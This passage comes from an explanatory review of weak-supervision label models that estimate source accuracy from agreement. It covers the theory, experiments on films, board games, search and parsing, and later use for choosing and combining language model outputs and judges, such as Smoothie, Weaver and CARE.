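This has the same form as the equation for spam votes, and three sources solve it in the same way:

Aa = √(Cab · Cac / Cbc)

If the true values of A are 1.2, 1.5 and 2, the observed averages are 1.8, 2.4 and 3, and the formula gives √(1.8 × 2.4 / 3) = 1.2 for the first source. The paper's printed version mistakenly squares Cbc, which would give 0.69 here, an impossible value because cosh is never below 1.

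For labels on a sphere, cos replaces cosh. In the hyperbolic case, the error is of order n^(−1/2), but the bound grows quickly if the sources' answers are far apart. It contains the factor cosh(Δ)^(3/2), where Δ is a distance that two sources' answers are unlikely to differ by more than. This factor is about 7 for Δ = 2 and 640 for Δ = 5.

### Guarantees for the end model

Vishwakarma and colleagues also ask how much an end model loses by learning from weak labels. They study a model that weights each training example depending on how similar it is to the new one, then predicts the label with the smallest weighted sum of squared distances to the training labels. With n correctly labeled training examples, the model's expected squared error exceeds the best achievable error by an amount of order n^(−1/4).

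For finite sets of labels, they stay close to this rate by correcting the distances for errors in the pseudolabels. Suppose there are two labels, A and B, at distance 1, and the pseudolabel is wrong 10 percent of the time. When the model scores A as a possible prediction, the correction replaces the distance of 0 to a pseudolabel A with −0.125, and the distance of 1 to a pseudolabel B with 1.125. If the true label is A, the average is 0.9 × (−0.125) + 0.1 × 1.125 = 0, and if the true label is B, the average is 1. These are the true distances, so random errors in the pseudolabels cancel over many data points.

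The correction requires knowing how often each label turns into each other label, which comes from the estimated θ values. It fails if two true labels produce the same distribution of pseudolabels, because nothing then distinguishes them. The proof also assumes that the model's total squared distance rises steadily as a prediction moves away from the best one.

The paper is inconsistent about the remaining √k/d term. The text describes it as a permanent addition to the end model's error, but the formula in the theorem multiplies it by n^(−1/2), so it would disappear with enough data. The text's version is safer to rely on, because a lasting error in θ generally leaves a lasting error in the corrected distances.

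For curved spaces, the end model trains directly on the sources' answers, with more weight on more accurate sources. Its excess error is again of order n^(−1/4), the same rate as with correct labels. This result assumes a condition on the shape of triangles in the space and a symmetry condition, which together let errors in opposite directions cancel.

### Tests on synthetic data

Vishwakarma and colleagues compared their estimators with the earlier one on simulated data. In the ranking test, the true label was always one of two orders of four items, and three sources had θ values of 6, 3 and 8. The sources were accurate, with even the weakest returning the exact order more than 85 percent of the time. As n grew to a million, the tensor estimator's error fell, while the earlier estimator's error stayed almost constant. That is consistent with bias in the earlier estimator, because more data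 reduces sampling error but not bias.

A harder test used two completely random sources and one with θ = 1. The tensor method again gave more accurate pseudolabels and a more accurate end model. In hyperbolic space, the cosh estimator also outperformed the earlier one, often by a factor of ten. In all of these tests, the sources' errors came from known distributions, so the results support the mathematics but don't show how well real sources fit the assumptions.

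### The objection to independence

Rühling Cachay, Boecking and Dubrawski (*End-to-End Weak Supervision*, 2021) argue that label models make "assumptions that rarely hold in practice". One is that the user has correctly listed which sources are correlated. Another is that a source's errors are spread randomly over the data, whereas a real rule may work well on long reviews and badly on short ones. They point out that popular software usually assumes conditional independence, even though methods for learning the correlations exist.

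They also found that an end model trained on majority-vote labels beat every triplet method they tabulated on four of five text classification tasks. On Amazon reviews, with 175 sources, its F1 score was 84.2, compared with 79.4 for the best triplet method. With that many sources, some are likely to overlap, but the comparison does not show that correlation caused the gap. Their own method trains a neural network alongside the end model to weight each source separately for each example. It scored 86.6 on the same task, but it has no proof of consistency, and they acknowledge that training the two networks together could in principle produce a useless solution.

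Correlated errors can make the weights imprecise, and they can also make the most accurate source look the least accurate. Suppose two film critics copy part of their opinion from the same early review. They share an error with variance 4, and each adds an independent error with variance 1, so each has a mean squared error of 5. A third critic works alone and has a mean squared error of 3. The mean squared distance is 2 between the copying critics and 8 between either of them and the third. The isotropic shortcut then estimates mean squared errors of 1, 1 and 7, instead of the true 5, 5 and 3.

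The label model can still handle correlations the user knows about. If the user lists the two copying critics as correlated, the algorithm never puts them in the same group of three. With a fourth, independent critic whose mean squared error is also 3, it can compare one copying critic with the two independent ones. The copying critic's distance from each independent critic is 8, and the independent critics are 6 apart, so its estimated error is ½(8 + 8 − 6) = 5, which is correct.

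This defence needs the right list and enough independent sources. If all the critics had read the same review, every pair would be correlated, and no valid group of three would remain.

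## Experimental results and later use on language model outputs

### Film ratings

Shin and colleagues used film ratings for their main test on real sources. The true label was a film's average user rating on the database TMDb, and the sources were its ratings on IMDb, Rotten Tomatoes and MovieLens. The end model predicted the TMDb rating from other facts about the film, such as its genre, running time and the number of Facebook likes its actors had. In a second version of the task, the model ranked sets of five films. The team drew 5,000 sets for training and 1,000 for testing, and no film appeared in both groups.

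The table gives the end model's error on the test films. The ranking error is a Kendall tau distance, apparently expressed as the share of pairs ranked in the wrong order, so random guessing would score about 0.5.

| Training labels | Ranking error | Rating error (mean squared) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of true labels | 0.2731 | 0.3357 |
| 25% of true labels | 0.2465 | 0.2705 |
| 50% of true labels | 0.2313 | 0.2399 |
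| All true labels | 0.2282 | 0.2106 |
| Rotten Tomatoes alone | 0.2495 | 0.4272 |
| IMDb alone | 0.2289 | 0.2990 |
| MovieLens alone | 0.2358 | 0.2690 |
| Three sites, equal votes | 0.2273 | 0.2754 |
| Three sites, weighted | 0.2274 | 0.2451 |
| Three sites and three poor sources, equal votes | 0.2504 | not reported |
| Three sites and three poor sources, weighted | 0.2437 | not reported |

When all three sources were good, weighting them made no difference to the rankings. With or without weighting, the pseudolabels were as useful as the full set of true labels. Weighting did cut the error in predicting the ratings themselves by 11 percent. On that task, equal votes did worse than MovieLens alone, but the weighted combination did nearly as well as training on half of the true labels.

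The three poor sources ranked films by popularity, revenue and number of votes. Adding them raised the ranking error by 0.0231 with equal votes and by 0.0163 with weights, so weighting prevented only about 30 percent of the increase. The weighted combination of six sources was also clearly worse than IMDb alone. One likely reason is that the team used the isotropic shortcut, which makes weights too equal for rankings. Another is that popularity, revenue and vote counts all reflect how many people saw a film, so their errors are probably similar. The paper does not test either explanation.

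Films are a favourable case, because each good source already averages many people's opinions of the same film. The team also tried simulated sources, most of them close to random. With 12 of these, the end model beat one trained on 20 percent of the true labels. The Snorkel baseline, which treats each ordering as a separate class, did not match the new method even with 18 sources.

### Board games, web search and parsing

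On the BoardGameGeek dataset, the sources were much cruder and used counts of how many people owned, wanted, wished for, offered for trade or commented on a game. For rankings, training on 5,000 sets with pseudolabels gave an error of 0.1915, about the same as training on 250 correctly labelled sets (0.1921). Training on 500 correctly labelled sets gave an error of 0.1829.

The method did poorly at predicting the games' ratings. A model trained on 14,422 pseudolabels had a mean squared error of 0.8824, nearly twice the 0.4605 of the same kind of model trained on 144 true labels. Shin and colleagues call the pseudolabel model's performance comparable to that of a model trained on 1,442 true labels, but they deliberately chose those labels to be unrepresentative, and that model still had a lower error of 0.8043.

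The difference between the two tasks is unsurprising, because the number of owners can indicate which of two games people prefer but not whether a game deserves a 6 or an 8. The team had to rescale the counts to get numerical guesses. If the rescaling shifts every source's guesses in the same direction, the error can't be detected from the distances between sources.

The web-search test used MSLR-WEB10K, a Microsoft dataset in which people graded how relevant documents are to a query. The label sources included click counts and BM25, a standard formula that scores documents by the query words they contain. The method's ranking error was 0.3929, compared with 0.4001 for BM25 alone, 0.4003 for training on 10 percent of the true labels, and 0.3736 for training on 25 percent. Its improvement over BM25 and the 10 percent baseline is at most about the size of the variation between runs.

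Shin and colleagues also combined dependency parsers, programs that link each word in a sentence to the word it grammatically depends on. They used three existing parsers for each of four datasets and measured the share of words linked correctly.

| Dataset | Combined | Best single parser |
|---|---|---|
| Czech, PDT | 87.3% | 86.1% |
| English, EWT | 79.5% | 79.2% |
| English, LinES | 85.0% | 84.7% |
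| English, ParTUT | 86.6% | 86.9% |

The combination performed best on three of the four datasets, mostly by small margins. But the team used some true labels to estimate each parser's distance from the truth, so this experiment does not test estimation without labels. The paper also gives no equal-vote result for parsing.

The remaining two applications used synthetic data. In hyperbolic space, the team generated points along a curve and added noise to produce the sources' answers. Weighting consistently beat the Fréchet mean, and both beat models trained on 80 to 100 points with slightly noisy labels. For random graphs, the team drew the sources' answers from the label model itself. Weighting helped when the sources differed in quality and made little difference otherwise.

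The ranking tests on films and board games and the hyperbolic test used the isotropic shortcut. The web-search test followed the same set-up as the other ranking tests. The regression and random-graph tests used the three-source formula for real numbers. None of these experiments used the quadratic version of the triplet method, which is the version Theorem 4.1 covers, so the ranking results are evidence only for the shortcut.

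### Shin's suggestion about human preferences

In a July 2024 post for Snorkel AI, Changho Shin suggested that the approach could help align language models "by accurately modeling human rankings for model responses". Developers often train a language model on people's judgements of which responses are better. If several annotators rank the same responses, the label model can treat each annotator as a source and estimate whose rankings to trust.

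The 2022 paper did not test this. All its real rankings were of films, board games or search results. The label model also assumes one true ranking for each set of responses, so if two annotators disagree because they value different things, it treats the difference as error. This problem is more serious for preferences than for the tasks in the paper.

The same post describes separate research on training strong models with labels from weaker ones. Shin reports that this works better when more of the training examples contain both easy patterns, which the weak model can recognise, and hard patterns, which the strong model can learn. The 2022 estimator addresses a different problem, how to combine several sets of imperfect labels.

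### Smoothie

The first prominent use of the estimator on language model outputs was Smoothie, a method published in December 2024 by Guha and colleagues at Stanford. It chooses between language models without using the correct answers. Smoothie treats each model as a source and its response to a prompt as an estimate of the ideal response.

Smoothie first runs every model on every prompt. A small text-embedding model then turns each prompt and response into a vector, placing texts with similar meanings close together. Smoothie uses the squared distances between the models' vectors and the isotropic shortcut to calculate a θ for each model. Since it can't average summaries like numbers, it returns the response of the model with the highest θ. Guha and colleagues explain that a model scores well if its responses lie near the centre of the group and badly if they are outliers.

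The global version of Smoothie gives each model one score for the whole dataset. The local version averages the distances only over a prompt's nearest neighbours, the other prompts most similar to it, so a model can score highly on legal questions and poorly on trivia. The local version worked best with a single neighbour and got steadily worse with more. The consistency theorems don't explain this, since they rely on averaging over many data points.

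Guha and colleagues tested the global version on seven datasets with two pools of models, one with about 3 billion parameters per model and one with about 7 billion. It ranked the best model first in 9 of the 14 pairings of dataset and pool. The rank correlation between its scores and the models' true performance averaged 0.72, where 1 means a perfect ordering. On AlpacaEval, a test of how well models follow instructions, the correlation was only 0.46.

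The method failed on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, with the smaller models. The model it chose answered 32.1 percent correctly, compared with 32.7 percent for a random choice and 38.7 percent for a choice made using 50 labelled questions. With the larger models, its choice answered 68.3 percent correctly, compared with 65.8 percent for the choice based on labels.

On a mixture of three question-answering and text-extraction datasets, the local version reached 75.0 percent accuracy with the larger models, compared with 73.2 percent for always using the best single model and 65.4 percent for random choice. Guha and colleagues list two main weaknesses: embeddings may capture only some aspects of meaning, and the method assumes that the models' errors are independent.

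Later comparisons were less favourable. In *Scoring, Reasoning, and Selecting the Best!*, Chen, Ji and colleagues (2025) tested the global version with four models on TriviaQA, two mathematics datasets and AlpacaEval. It averaged 60.5, above random choice at 54.2 but below the best single model at 62.7. Their own method, in which the models grade each other's responses, averaged 67.4 with equally weighted grades and 67.8 with learned weights. Most of the gain therefore came from having models grade responses rather than from learning the weights.

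On TriviaQA, Smoothie again did worse than random choice, with 63.0 percent against 68.4. Its score equals that of Qwen2-7B, which suggests that it selected this model. The pool also contained Qwen2.5-7B, a close relative with almost the same accuracy, while the two unrelated models scored 75.3 and 72.7. Smoothie may have rated the two Qwen models highly because they were similar to each other.

Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Routing with Generated Data*, compared routers trained on artificial questions. They used a variant of Smoothie that scores models on stored responses to avoid running every model on each new prompt. A vote among the three large models it ranked highest was right 59.2 to 59.9 percent of the time, depending on the source of the questions. Their own router, which scores models by how often they agree with the consensus, reached 61.1 to 63.1 percent. It was the only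 method that consistently matched or beat a vote among three randomly chosen large models. With smaller models, Smoothie also beat the random vote.

### How often language models share errors

If language models often make the same mistakes, their agreement is weaker evidence that they are accurate. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average. Random choice among the wrong options would give 33 percent, but even models with unrelated errors would probably agree more often than that, because some wrong options are more plausible than others. Models from the same company agreed on more wrong answers, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different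 companies.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured what this costs a panel of nine language models from seven families. The task was to decide how two sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other, and the reference answer was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

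9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

The panel was right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with about 94 percent for a simulated panel of independent judges with the same error rates. The best single model was right 71.8 percent of the time. Across all of Kohli's datasets, established ways of reweighting the judges closed at most 11 percent of the gap, even with access to the correct answers. Kohli did not test the triplet method, but better estimates of each judge's accuracy would not add the independent information that the panel lacks.

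Using more capable models as judges does not make their errors independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models which of two responses was better. Ten judges built from five small open models had an average error correlation of 0.21. For GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, the correlation was 0.56, and all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. They were still far more accurate than the small models, and their majority vote was right 93.3 percent of the time. Adding the three Gemini models and five open models increased the independent evidence but lowered the majority vote's accuracy to 91.5 percent.

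Correlation this strong would make the triplet method greatly underestimate the judges' error rates. Suppose three judges are each wrong 8 percent of the time, with an error correlation of 0.56 between every pair. Each pair then disagrees on 6.5 percent of cases, and the formula from the spam example gives each judge an error rate of about 3.4 percent. The judges would still get equal weights, as they should, but the pseudolabels would look much more certain than they are.

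### Combining judges and verifiers

Developers also use language models to check the work of other models, and combining several imperfect checkers is a weak supervision problem. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, by Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues including Sala (2025), introduced Weaver, which combines 33 checkers. Some are language models prompted to act as judges, and the others are reward models, which developers train to score responses.

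For each question, Llama 3.3 70B writes 100 responses, and every verifier scores each of them. Weaver turns the scores into yes-or-no votes, discards the least useful verifiers and estimates the accuracy of the rest from how often they agree. It then picks the response most likely to be correct. This is the same idea as in the 2022 paper, but Weaver uses an older estimator for binary labels. It also needs correct answers for about 1 percent of the data to estimate statistics such as how often responses are right.

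Weaver chose a correct response 87.7 percent of the time, averaged over four sets of mathematics, science and general-knowledge questions. Taking the most common answer gave 72.2 percent, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini scored 86.7 percent with one attempt per question. Weaver also beat a plain average of the same verifiers' scores by 2.4 to 10.1 points, depending on the dataset. The verifiers differed widely in quality, which favours learned weights over equal ones. The gains shrank as Saad-Falcon and colleagues added more verifiers, which they attribute to biases the verifiers share on hard questions.

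*CARE*, by Zhao, Shin, Sala and colleagues (2026), contains the most direct test of the 2022 estimator on language model judges. They had 11 to 20 small models score texts and compared several ways of combining the scores. The table gives the average distance between the combined score and the human score, so lower is better.

| Dataset | Plain average | 2022 estimator | CARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASSET | 33.66 | 33.93 | 27.63 |
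| FeedbackQA | 0.830 | 0.875 | 0.730 |
| Review-5K | 2.274 | 2.602 | 1.957 |
| Summarize | 1.394 | 1.362 | 1.325 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.686 | 0.680 | 0.623 |
| Yelp | 1.037 | 0.987 | 0.694 |

The 2022 estimator did worse than a plain average on three datasets and slightly better on the other three. CARE had the lowest error on all six. It assumes that judges' scores depend on both the quality of a text and hidden confounders, such as a shared preference for long answers. It splits the inverse covariance matrix of the scores into two parts, one for direct links between a few judges and one for hidden influences on many judges. It then treats the strongest hidden influence as quality and weights each judge by how closely its scores follow that influence.

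On Review-5K, a set of peer reviews, one of the other hidden influences had a correlation of 0.49 with review length. This is consistent with judges rewarding length, but does not prove that they do.

CARE replaces the assumption of independent errors with the assumption that quality is the strongest shared influence on the judges' scores. If length influenced all their scores more than quality did, CARE would estimate length instead of quality. Zhao and colleagues suggest checking against a small set of human ratings when this is a risk.

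Their results on six classification and preference datasets were more mixed. The version of CARE in the table was less accurate than a plain average on three of them, including one set of human preferences where it scored 54.3 percent and the average scored 63.4 percent. A second version, which uses products of three groups of judges' scores, beat the plain average on all six datasets, while the 2022 estimator beat the plain average on two.
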